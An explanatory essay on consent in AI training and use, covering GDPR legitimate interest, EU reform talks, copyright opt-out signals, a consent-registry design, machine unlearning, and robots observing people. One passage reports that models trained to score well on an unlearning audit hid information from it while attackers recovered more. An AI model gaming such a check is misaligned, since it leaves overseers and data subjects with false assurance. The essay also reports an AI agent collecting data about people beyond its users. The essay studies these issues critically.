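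Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, starts with a higher-stakes case, in which the buyer of a self-driving car signs forms but the pedestrians the car might hit do not. In a town of 10,000 people who are each 99.9% likely to agree, the chance of unanimous consent is about 0.005%. Green also thinks individual forms are impractical and wants the public to decide through representative government. A vote by the town council would give pedestrians some control over the cars without getting each person's consent.

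Asking for people's approval therefore makes most sense when the user can name them and the system enters their protected sphere, as when it grades pupils' essays. For the Lisbon trip, the agent should ask Leila before sending her passport number to anyone. The stranger who missed the cheap seat has to rely on consumer and competition law.

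## Consent to the use of data for training

Suppose Maya keeps a public blog about caring for her father, and a company wants to train a language model on it. With an opt-in, the company uses the blog only if she agrees. With an opt-out, it uses the blog unless she objects. It can also rely on a legal ground other than consent and use the blog without asking her.

The difference matters most when Maya does nothing, which is what most people do.

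| Arrangement | If Maya does nothing | If Maya says no | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The company leaves her blog out | The company leaves her blog out | A singer who licenses her voice |
| Opt-out | The company trains on it | The company must leave it out | The EU's copyright rule on data mining |
| Another legal ground | The company trains on it | The company may carry on if its reasons outweigh hers | "Legitimate interest" under the GDPR |

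*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) describes the opt-out arrangement as "opt-in by default", because anyone who stays silent is included. An opt-out gives Maya a way to refuse, but a developer who relies on her silence is still acting without her consent.

### What the GDPR accepts instead of consent

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, such as Maya's posts about her father's dementia. Consent is one of six legal grounds on which a company may use such data. If the company relies on consent, silence does not count as agreement, and agreement to one purpose does not cover another. So if Maya agrees to let a blog host publish her posts, she has not agreed to let it train a model on them.

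A company that scrapes the web can hardly meet these conditions. It doesn't know who most of the people in its data are, so it cannot ask them. Developers therefore often rely on the ground called legitimate interest, although lawyers have disputed whether it covers training, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus*. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* sets out the test, which has three steps:

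1. The company names an interest that is lawful, real and precise. "Improving our products" is too vague, but "reducing errors in answers to Czech speakers" might do.
2. It shows that using the data is necessary, so that no suitable alternative would intrude less on people.
3. It shows that the rights and interests of the people in the data do not override its own.

A company that relies on legitimate interest has to prove that it meets each step of the test, but it also makes the first assessment itself, and a regulator or court may review that assessment only much later. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and using AI models, but only case by case and never by default. The Board wanted companies to consider where the data came from, what people could reasonably expect and how the processing would affect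 them.

The test considers people's expectations, so it slightly resembles predicted consent, but it requires less. A company could be certain that most bloggers would refuse and still conclude that its interest outweighs theirs. Some uses of data need a ground like this, since a shop could not keep records of suspected fraud if the suspects could veto them. Training is different because one blogger's refusal hardly affects the model, so letting people refuse would not defeat the purpose. A developer could answer that refusals add up, and that finding one person's words in billions of scraped pages is difficult. The difficulty is a reason to make refusing easy before scraping starts, when the developer can still skip the page.

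### The Cologne ruling

A German court applied the test in May 2025. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its models on the public posts of adults who use Facebook and Instagram in the EU. Users could object through an online form or make their posts private. A consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the plan, and on 23 May the court refused. After a summary examination, it accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, partly because Meta would use only public posts and users could object.

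Four days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner decided, in agreement with the other German regulators, not to start urgent proceedings against Meta. The commissioner took account of the ruling and thought acting in Germany alone was a poor way to settle differences between European regulators, who were planning to evaluate Meta's approach.

The ruling gives only limited support to training without consent, because it came from one court in urgent proceedings and depended on protections that a company scraping the open web may not offer. Even on Facebook, those protections worked less well for people without accounts, such as a neighbour whom a user had written about, who had little reason to know there was anything to object to.

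### What the EU's governments agreed in October 2026

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wants to write legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR through a new Article 88c in its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, took most of 2026 to settle their position. They kept the article in February. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they opposed it. In May the Council's presidency moved the article into a recital, part of a law's explanatory preamble, and in September the presidency restored it as Article 88 bis.

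On 21 October the governments agreed on a text that includes the article (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text, though Germany's known objections were more about cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment than about training.

The text is the Council's negotiating position, not law. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once Parliament has adopted its own position, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Cornelißen expects that in February 2027. Until the two agree on a final version, the GDPR applies unchanged.

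Article 88 bis would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. According to IlSoftware.it's *GDPR, l'UE apre all'AI senza consenso*, AI development would not count as a legitimate interest in itself, so a company would still have to name a purpose and pass all three steps of the legitimate interest test. noyb, the privacy group that Max Schrems founded, calls the change "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). Its claim that any use of data "in the context of AI" would automatically become lawful goes further than the text.

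European Law Blog warns, more cautiously, that by naming AI as a proper use of this ground, lawmakers settle in advance part of what each company should have to prove, which may influence the balancing that follows. The provision also covers the operation of AI systems, so it would reach whatever people type into a chatbot, such as Maya's questions about her father's tablets. The risks to him from those questions differ from the risks of scraping an old blog post, and a case-by-case test would weigh them separately.

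Two other changes would affect what companies can train on. The Council would allow health data and other sensitive data in a training set only as an incidental residue. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if it could not, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A developer could not seek out blogs about dementia, but it might collect Maya's along with everything else. The Council would also stop treating pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, as personal data when the recipient cannot identify the people behind it. The GDPR, including any right to object, might not apply to a developer that bought posts in that form.

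The most important change for consent is to the right to object. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to the use of one's data for AI, like the right the GDPR already gives people against direct marketing. The Council replaced it with a reference to the ordinary right in Article 21 of the GDPR, according to Soares's *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (2026). Under that article, a person must object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company may continue if it shows compelling reasons that override the person's interests, or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

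Suppose Maya objects because her posts reveal her father's illness. She has a fair chance of success, because that ground relates to her situation. If she simply doesn't want to help anyone build a chatbot, the company can reply that she has given no such ground. The unconditional right would let her object whatever her reasons, but under the ordinary right somebody else judges whether they are good enough, as in the complaints procedure in Hodel and Kotut's scheme.

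noyb adds that the reference to Article 21 gives people nothing new. That is correct for training based on legitimate interest, which the article covers already. Cornelißen reads the Council's text as extending the right to AI processing on every legal ground, which would be a small gain. The European Data Protection Board supported the unconditional right and also wanted companies to tell people in advance where possible. Advance notice may matter more than the wording of the right, since nobody objects to a use they have never heard of.

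### The copyright opt-out

Copyright gives Maya a stronger power in one respect. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a commercial AI developer, copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns), unless the rightholder has "expressly reserved" this use, for example by machine-readable means. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Maya needs no reason to reserve her rights, and the developer may not weigh its interests against hers.

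Copyright and privacy law protect different people, however. The copyright in a photograph of Maya's dinner party belongs to whoever took it. If Maya took it, she can reserve her rights in the picture, but the guests in it have to rely on the GDPR.

Opt-out signals are directed at crawlers, the programs that visit websites and copy their pages. A well-behaved crawler first requests the site's robots.txt file and checks it for instructions listed under its name. The lines `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /` instruct OpenAI's crawler to stay away from the whole site. Maya would need similar lines for every other crawler she wanted to exclude, such as CCBot. CCBot collects pages for Common Crawl, a public archive that is the main source of web data for training AI models.

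Content Signals, which the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, let a site state a purpose instead. A site can use the line `Content-Signal: ai-train=no` to refuse training by anyone, and can combine it with permission for search engines. The TDM Reservation Protocol puts the reservation in a separate file, in a page's code or in the information a server sends with the page. None of these signals can stop a crawler that ignores them. To block it, a server or network must refuse its requests, which would be exclusion by design.

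Courts have not settled which signals count as a valid objection. A court in Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. In Hamburg, one court suggested that a refusal in ordinary language might be enough, and the appeal court called the question disputed. The case then went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had not decided it by October 2026. The EU's Court of Justice still has to rule on whether Article 4 applies to training language models at all.

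The EU is moving away from browser signals for privacy choices. The Commission had proposed letting people set their cookie choices once in their browser and requiring websites to respect them. The Council removed this from its October text. It kept the banners but wants sites to offer refusal in one click and wait four months before asking again.

### Who writes the signal

Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, measured where opt-out signals come from. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists derived from Common Crawl, and 3,445,751 sites responded. A site counted as opting out if it barred a named AI crawler from the whole site, carried a line or tag refusing AI training, used the TDM Reservation Protocol, or refused in plain language in certain files.

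Lawenda then compared each robots.txt file with the templates that web platforms and hosting firms generate. This separated the files into refusals that a company had set by default, refusals that a site's owner had switched on, files that several sites shared word for word, and files unique to one site. As a check on the method, a language model labelled 300 sites without access to Lawenda's results. For 299 of them, its label matched Lawenda's on whether the site opted out.

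About 1.3% of sites (45,837) opted out. The share ran from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic, and one company accounts for most of that gap. Shoptet, a platform that hosts online shops, writes the robots.txt files for its customers. Around the end of August 2026, it began adding a line that allows search engines but not AI training. That line produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 70% on the Slovak one. Without it, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%.

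Shop owners can change the setting that refuses AI training on their sites, but most keep the platform's default. On platforms that refuse training by default, the refusal was in place on 60% to 95% of sites, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on. Owners on one platform are unlikely to object to AI training about thirty times as often as owners on another, so the figures mostly reflect the defaults the platforms chose.

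The three-quarters figure covers only the sites on Common Crawl's lists, not the whole Czech and Slovak web. The lists leave out most sites that block Common Crawl's crawler, and those sites are opting out by definition. Lawenda measured the effect with a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry. Of the sites that responded, 4.30% opted out. Platform defaults produced only 30% of those opt-outs. Files unique to one site produced 47%, although the labelling suggested that software had generated many files of this kind too.

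Lawenda calls a signal that an intermediary sets for its users "delegated consent". The term is generous, because people who delegate a decision normally know they have done so, and nobody has yet surveyed Shoptet's customers to find out whether they know about the setting. By the standard European law applies to pre-ticked boxes, a preselected line is poor evidence that a shopkeeper has decided to refuse.

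The directive refers to a reservation by the rightholder, and whether a platform's default counts as one is legally open. The Hamburg appeal court credited a photographer with a reservation that an image agency had made, but the agency was acting under a contract with the photographer. If a developer ignores the default line on a Shoptet shop because it doesn't show that the owner refuses, the developer must also accept that the absence of a line on the other 98.7% of sites doesn't show that their owners agree. Many of those sites use platforms that write no signal.

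Wrongly assuming consent is also harder to undo than wrongly assuming refusal. If a platform refuses on behalf of a shopkeeper who would have agreed, the developer loses some product pages, and the shop may be less visible to AI assistants until the owner changes the setting. If the platform stays silent on behalf of a shopkeeper who would have refused, the shop's text goes into a model, and removing it is much harder. Refusal is therefore the safer default when nobody has asked the owner, but asking is better. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, which records a decision by the person entitled to make it under the law.

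### Whether crawlers obey

The evidence on whether crawlers respect these signals is mixed. Lawenda's Slovak sample suggests indirectly that Common Crawl does. Sites that block Common Crawl's crawler made up 2.75% of the sites missing from its list but only 0.35% of the sites on it, as one would expect if the crawler skipped sites that block it.

Hutiri and colleagues collect less encouraging results. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that bots comply less with robots.txt instructions as these become more restrictive, that many bots rarely check the file, and that malicious ones pose as bots with wider access. Cui and colleagues, also in 2025, found cases in which crawlers ignored the instructions. Lee and colleagues found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset for training models on images and text. This means that the dataset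 often includes material against people's stated wishes, though it doesn't prove that crawlers disobeyed the notices, because they may not be able to read them.

Opt-out signals would leave gaps even if every crawler obeyed them. A robots.txt file covers a website, not a work, so if someone reposts Maya's photographs on a site without a signal, crawlers may take them from there. Many sites also refuse only one company's crawlers, with the share ranging from 20% in Poland to 42% in Slovakia among sites that opt out by naming crawlers. A signal also has no effect on copies that crawlers made before it was posted.

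### The scope problem

Pistilli and Trevelin argue that even if every developer asked first, consent to generative training would fail, because it could be neither informed nor specific. They call this the scope problem. People care less about the training itself than about what the model will later produce. A generative model can produce an endless variety of things in contexts nobody has thought of, so nobody can know what they are agreeing to.

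In one example, a voice actor records speech for a text-to-speech system and gives permission for its use in audiobooks. The trained model could make the same voice deliver hate speech, endorse a politician or give financial advice. More training could move the model even further from what the actor had in mind.

Hardly any consent would be valid, however, if people had to foresee every result. A patient cannot foresee everything that may follow from an operation. In Demski's definition of informed consent, a person agrees to a range of possible outcomes, and an actor could likewise agree to training after learning what kinds of speech the model may produce. But the actor's consent sets no limit on what the model reads out, which could be a political speech as readily as a novel. A surgeon, by contrast, knows that a patient who agrees to have her appendix removed has not permitted anything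 else. The actor's consent therefore fails mainly because it isn't specific, and limits on use might make it valid.

The problem is also worse for some people than for others. A model that imitates a voice or a face can produce things that seem to come from a particular person, who then has to deal with the consequences. Maya's recipes are a few pages among billions, and hardly any output will be recognisably hers. She may have other reasons to refuse training, but there is little risk that a model's output will be attributed to her.

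Contracts are one way to set limits. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has made agreements with the voice companies Replica Studios and Narrativ that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how their voices are used. Pistilli and Trevelin find it unclear how far these agreements protect actors. A contract binds only the companies that signed it, and the actor has to discover a breach before doing anything about it.

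### Checking consent when someone uses the model

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose checking consent each time a user makes a request to a model. They argue that at the training stage, artists must either agree to every future use or give up any benefit from the technology, whereas they could set conditions on a request for a particular song or picture. Sony also owns a large music business and would profit from a system that charges for such requests, which is a reason to look closely at whose permission the system would record.

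The design divides a request into parts. In "turn this image into a Ghibli anime style", the image is what they call the descriptor and the Ghibli style is the transformation. A phrase such as "for an Instagram post" would be a qualifier. Studio Ghibli is a specific reference, so there is somebody whose conditions the system can check. "Anime" alone is generic and belongs to nobody. The system then works as follows:

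1. Rights holders enter their conditions in a database called the consent registry. They can permit some uses and not others, set an end date, and change or revoke their permission. Works and people that aren't in the registry are off limits.
2. A user makes a request, and a program called the User Intent Agent picks out the specific works and people it refers to.
3. A second program, the Opt-in Agent, looks these up in the registry and compares the conditions with the request.
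4. If the request meets all the conditions, the model produces the output, and the system logs the use so that the rights holder can receive credit and payment. If not, the system explains the problem and suggests a request that would pass.
5. A final check covers how the user intends to share the result.

The music case study uses the real conditions set by Grimes, a Canadian musician who lets people use an AI version of her voice. A user asks for Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice. The Opt-in Agent finds Grimes in the registry, with permission to combine her voice with a user's original material. She has not permitted its use on somebody else's song, so the request fails. It would have failed anyway, because "Rolling in the Deep" is not in the registry. The system then suggests that the user upload their own tune and lyrics, which Grimes does allow people to combine with her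 voice.

This solves much of the scope problem for people in Grimes's position. She didn't have to foresee that someone would want her to sing that song, because the system applied a condition she had already stated. Her permission was specific, and she can withdraw it for future requests.

The case study is a worked example, and Hutiri and colleagues did not test a working system on real users. They acknowledge that nobody has established how accurately software could carry out such checks, and that users may try to trick it. A user could describe Grimes's voice in detail without naming her, and the design does not handle generic requests well. It might also favour artists who are already famous, because users ask for them by name. Many artists oppose any use of AI in their field, and more detailed conditions do not address that objection.

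Another weakness is that the registry could record a rights holder's permission instead of the artist's. A song can have several performers, songwriters, a record label and a publisher, and a company may own the rights. If a label owns a recording and agrees to its use, the registry would list it as permitted even if the singer would have refused. That may be correct for copyright, but it is not the singer's consent. Hutiri and colleagues also want the registry to cover voice and style, which copyright mostly doesn't protect. For those, it would make sense to accept an entry only from the person concerned.

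The check also limits only how people use the model. A model that has learned Grimes's voice can still imitate it, and anyone who obtained a copy could run it without the registry. The design therefore follows the use rule described earlier, not the capacity rule. Hutiri and colleagues keep opt-in for training as a separate protection. Without it, a developer could train on everything first and ask permission only for the outputs.

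Maya would gain the least. Nobody is likely to ask a model for dumplings in her style, so the system would hardly ever look her up. Deleting her entry from the registry also would not remove anything a model had already learned from her blog.

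## Withdrawing consent after a model has learned

Suppose the company had asked Maya first, and she had agreed to let it train a language model on her blog. Two years later she regrets having written so openly about her father and withdraws her consent, which the GDPR lets her do at any time. The company can quickly delete its copy of the blog, but that doesn't change the model's parameters.

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each meant to reduce its errors on a small batch of text. A batch can change nearly all the parameters slightly, so no particular parameter holds Maya's posts, and the ones her posts changed also reflect other people's text. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) gives two further reasons why nobody can just subtract her contribution. Each step builds on the ones before it, so every update after her posts depends on them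 indirectly. Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the batches, so two runs on the same text produce different models. Comparing a model trained with her blog to one trained without it would therefore not isolate the blog's effect.

Pistilli and Trevelin call this the temporality problem, in which people can consent at a particular moment but cannot withdraw that consent in the same way. They add that text generated by one model may end up in the training data of others, which Maya's withdrawal does not cover.

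### What the company might delete

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing data's influence on a model from suppressing certain outputs. Deleting the stored record is a third task, and a company can do any one of the three without the others.

If the company deletes the record, the blog cannot go into the next model, but the current one does not change. If the company adds a filter that hides any mention of her father's diagnosis from users, the blog's influence on the parameters remains, and it has to store the diagnosis so that the filter can recognise it.

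Removing the influence does not guarantee anything about outputs either. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included people's holiday photographs from Disney World. Similarly, a model that never saw Maya's blog might guess her father's illness from other families' stories and a few details in a user's question.

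The remedy that matters most depends on the complaint. Bogen and colleagues point out that suppressing outputs might not be a relevant remedy for someone who objects to their data being used without consent. Maya has withdrawn permission to use her writing, so she can ask for deletion and removal. Her father, who never agreed to anything, probably cares more about whether strangers can get his diagnosis out of the model.

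### Training again, in whole or in part

Under Bourtoule and colleagues' strict definition of unlearning, training on data and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution of possible models as never training on it. Retraining from scratch without Maya's blog automatically meets this definition, but it means discarding the old model and paying to train a new one.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, recommends that developers who still have their training data retrain periodically to honour requests to erase personal data, unless the burden would be disproportionate. Ideally they would do so within the GDPR's time limit of one month, or up to three for complex requests. Pistilli and Trevelin question whether this is realistic, especially for open-source models with no business behind them. Developers told the ICO, the British data protection regulator, that retraining to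 erase someone's data would be impractical or impossible, and offered output filters instead.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, which works like this:

1. The developer divides the data into shards, so that each record is in exactly one of them.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard.
3. To answer a query, the system combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote.
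4. When somebody withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the model for that shard.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires 1/20 of the computation of a full retraining. That fraction grows as requests accumulate, because they fall on different shards. If n deletions fall at random on S shards, the expected share of shards affected is 1 − (1 − 1/S)ⁿ. For 20 deletions and 20 shards, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64% (roughly 13 shards).

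| Deletion requests | Share of shards to retrain if the company handles the requests together | Total cost if it handles each one immediately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% of a full retraining |
| 5 | 23% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% |
| 60 | 95% | 300% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard. They also divide each shard into slices, add the slices one at a time during training, and save the model before each addition. The developer can then restart training from the last version saved before the withdrawn record was added.

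With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletion requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each model saw too little data. Starting each model from one already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss to about two points, but sharding cannot remove anything the starting model had learned.

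The arithmetic also holds only if each person's data is in a single shard. If Maya's 30 posts were scattered at random, her request alone would affect about 79% of the shards. The developer would have to group the data by person before training, which is difficult when scraped pages do not reliably identify their authors. Bogen and colleagues add that a developer cannot apply such a method to a model already trained in the ordinary way, and that it is very expensive at the scale of generative AI.

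### Altering the finished model

Most unlearning methods for language models avoid these drawbacks by making small changes to the existing parameters. One method reverses ordinary training by raising the model's error on Maya's posts, while trying to preserve its performance on everything else. Another trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about her. These methods are fast, but there is no proof that they remove the information.

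Researchers test unlearning methods by trying to recover the erased information. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that had supposedly unlearned facts such as postcodes and years of birth. Three common methods often appeared to have erased more than 80% of the facts. One got a perfect score on postcodes because the models gave nonsensical answers. When the testers changed how the models generated their answers, much of the information reappeared, and in one case only 3% of it had actually been forgotten.

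More determined attackers can train the model a little further to recover what it was meant to forget. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that when unlearning had kept the model useful for other tasks, such an attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method tested. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 methods on personal details from the emails of the energy company Enron and found that most mainly changed the model's last layers, leaving the earlier ones largely intact. Even with the paper's two improvements, further training brought back 30% to 32% of the details, though some of these may be guesses, since work email addresses often follow a pattern.

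Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, looked inside the models instead. They audited 398 public models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. They asked questions that pointed to an author without naming them, and kept only the questions on which the model didn't give the name. They then checked whether the name was still among the ten likeliest words in the model's middle layers. The score compares three models:

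score = (A_unlearned − A_never) / (A_original − A_never)

The score measures how much access to the names a model keeps after unlearning. It compares the share of questions for which the name turns up inside the original model, the unlearned model, and a model that never trained on the authors to be unlearned. If those shares were 60%, 45% and 10%, the unlearned model would keep 35 of the 50 percentage points separating the original from the never-trained model, for a score of 0.7. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the unlearned models kept more access to the names than the never-trained model had. Medians for individual unlearning methods ranged from 0 to 1.

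Models with higher scores recovered the facts faster under further training, but the score could not predict which facts would come back. A company using this audit could therefore tell Maya how leaky its model was overall, but not whether her father's diagnosis was safe. When Song and colleagues trained models to get low scores, the scores fell but attackers recovered more, because the training had hidden the information from the audit. A regulator that set a passing score would need to test recovery as well, or developers could meet the standard without deleting anything.

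These were research models, so the figures may not apply to commercial ones. But anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public, and Chen and colleagues note that attackers can also use the fine-tuning services that companies sell for closed models.

Proving to Maya that unlearning has worked creates a privacy risk. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) explains that a company can demonstrate unlearning by showing that the old and new models' outputs differ greatly on the deleted data. But anyone who queries the new model can notice its odd behaviour on that data and may infer what somebody wanted removed.

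### Modules that contributors can take back

Another approach keeps each contributor's influence separate from the start. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several blocks called experts and a router chooses which of them process each piece of text. The developers first train a model on public text. Each data owner then copies it, freezes the public part and trains one new expert, with its own router entry, on data that never leaves the owner's computers. The owners send back only the trained parts, which the developers combine.

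An owner can withdraw by having the developers remove the owner's expert and router entry. The rest of the model doesn't need retraining, because the owner's data changed no other parameters. If the developers have also run an optional step that adjusts all the router entries together, using public text that resembles each owner's data, the model might keep a faint trace of the withdrawn data.

Shi and colleagues combined the public model with seven experts, for areas such as news, code and mathematics, which raised its average benchmark score from 42.4 to 52.4. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks. They also tried to extract 10,000 mathematical documents by giving the model the opening of each one. The combined model reproduced 0.7% of them nearly word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on the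 mathematics data. They therefore recommend extra protection for sensitive data.

Removing an expert is much closer to real withdrawal than approximate unlearning, but it serves organisations better than individuals. If Maya's blog host contributed an expert trained on all its customers' posts, the host could withdraw it, but Maya could only ask the host to train a new one without her posts. If her blog was also in the public text, removing the expert would not be enough. Once the developers have published an expert, anyone with a copy can put it back.

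*FlexMoRE* (2026) keeps the experts separate and makes them smaller and more efficient, but some other later designs weaken the separation. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to the later stages of training, where a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. Freezing the shared parts no longer worked at those stages, so the researchers let some experts change them and then averaged the results. Removing one expert would leave its influence in the average, unless the developers had kept the separate versions and averaged them again without it. In *EMO* (2026), the modules emerge from the data during training instead of following predefined categories, so they need not correspond to contributors.

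### Limiting each person's effect in advance

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. Developers usually achieve it by capping each record's influence at every training step and adding random noise. Formally, a training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

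P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Suppose training without Maya's post about the diagnosis has a 10% chance of producing a model that reveals it, perhaps by a lucky guess. If ε is 0.1, including the post can raise the chance to at most about 11%. If ε is 1, the limit is about 27%, and if ε is 5, the formula allows any probability up to 100%. The limit applies to each record separately. With 30 posts and an ε of 0.1 for each, the combined ε is 3, which is too weak to guarantee anything useful here. To protect Maya as a person, the developer has to treat all her posts as one record.

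Bogen and colleagues report that some people think differential privacy makes it unnecessary to remove anyone's data after training. Bourtoule and colleagues disagree, because each record must still contribute something for the model to learn, whereas forgetting a record requires that it contribute nothing. Differential privacy also does not replace asking for consent, because it protects a person equally whether they agreed, refused or never heard of the company.

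### What regulators have ordered

Whether the GDPR applies to the model as well as the dataset depends on whether personal data can be extracted from the model. Data Protection Report's *The EDPB Opinion on training AI models using personal data* (2025) reports that the European Data Protection Board considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant, considering all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. Few language models will probably meet this standard. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken the opposite view, that language models do not store personal data. If the Board is right, a company that keeps running the model is still using Maya's data. The Board also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

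According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO has said that output filters do not amount to deleting data from a model. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* reports that in October 2026, after examining ten of the largest developers, the ICO also rejected technical complexity as an excuse for non-compliance and said that people must have effective ways to erase their data and object to its use. The ICO has not explained how developers should provide these with today's methods.

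Ireland's regulator acted earlier. In autumn 2026, to train X's models, the company's AI agent, Grok Bot, began collecting data about people other than its users, such as holiday photos that somebody had shared with a friend who used the agent. X suspended the training at the regulator's request, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*. Suspending training protects people like Leila, whose passport scan is in Maya's inbox, far better than trying to remove their data later.

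The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to destroy whole models. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had to delete any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum had to destroy its affected models within 90 days. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel report that a commissioner wrote that the agency had previously let violators keep technology that got much of its value from ill-gotten data. Later cases involved a diet app for children and Amazon's Ring cameras, according to CyberScoop.

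In a more recent case, the FTC alleged that the dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos without telling them or letting them opt out. Clarifai used the photos to train facial-recognition models. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai deleted the photos and the models after OkCupid settled in March 2026, 12 years after the data transfer. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and OkCupid paid no fine, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

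These cases concern companies that allegedly obtained or used data unlawfully, not people who agreed and then changed their minds. Destroying a model is a plausible remedy when a large part of its data was obtained or used that way. Bogen and colleagues think that requiring a model's destruction at one person's request would be an extreme reading of the GDPR's right to erasure, since the model also reflects data from thousands of others.

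### When one person's effect is close to nil

One can argue that withdrawing data from a large model has no practical effect. If the model would behave the same without Maya's blog, retraining it would use a great deal of money and energy for no noticeable change. With differential privacy, the developer can even prove a limit on how much her data affects the model. She has a real interest in keeping her father's diagnosis out of the model's answers, but a filter can do much of that for far less money and energy.

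The opposite argument is that consent settles who may use something, whether or not the use makes a difference. The robot would wrong Maya's son by secretly reading his diary even if nothing came of it. The argument from small effects would also apply to everyone who withdraws. If a million bloggers withdrew, the company could truthfully tell each of them that their posts hardly mattered, even if the million blogs together had greatly improved the model. And some writing can have a large effect even when the average effect is small, because models memorise some passages nearly word for word.

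Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different demands. The argument from small effects is a good reason not to retrain at once for Maya alone, but it doesn't justify putting her blog into the next model, since leaving it out takes the company almost no effort. A company that honours her withdrawal should therefore delete the record now, give her a date by which a model trained without her blog will replace the current one, and filter out private facts until then.

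A company that has published its model's parameters cannot keep that last promise, because it cannot recall the copies, and it should say so before anyone agrees. Patients can validly consent to irreversible surgery, but their surgeons tell them beforehand that it cannot be undone.

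## People observed by cameras, wearables and robots

A robot that needs people's consent to watch them has to watch them to find out whether they consent, whereas a surgeon can explain an operation before touching the patient.

The warnings that Demski wants on the packaging work fairly well for Maya, who chose the robot and had the chance to read them. The robot can assume that she accepts the cameras, and it may shut itself off if her behaviour later suggests that she has misunderstood.

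A dinner guest never sees the box, so the robot needs some other reason to believe that the guest agrees. ZDFheute's *Umfrage zu Smart Glasses* reports that in a German survey of more than 1,100 people, 76% did not want to be filmed with camera glasses, and 62% would not let a visitor wearing them into the house. If guests feel the same about a robot's cameras, the robot should put the chance of consent at about 24%. Under the point values used earlier, that is well within the range in which it should ask before acting, but it cannot ask someone it hasn't noticed.

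The robot can escape this circle if noticing people and recording them are separate acts. Someone who glances across a room to see whether a friend would mind a photo has not yet taken one. Similarly, the robot could detect that a person has come in, using a motion sensor or a camera whose images it discards at once. It could then announce its cameras and store nothing until the guest answers. The guest hasn't consented to the detection either, but it is brief, leaves no record and lets the guest choose whether to be recorded. This defence fails where even a glance is intrusive, as in a bathroom, so the robot should stay out of such rooms instead of going in to ask.

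### The recording light on smart glasses

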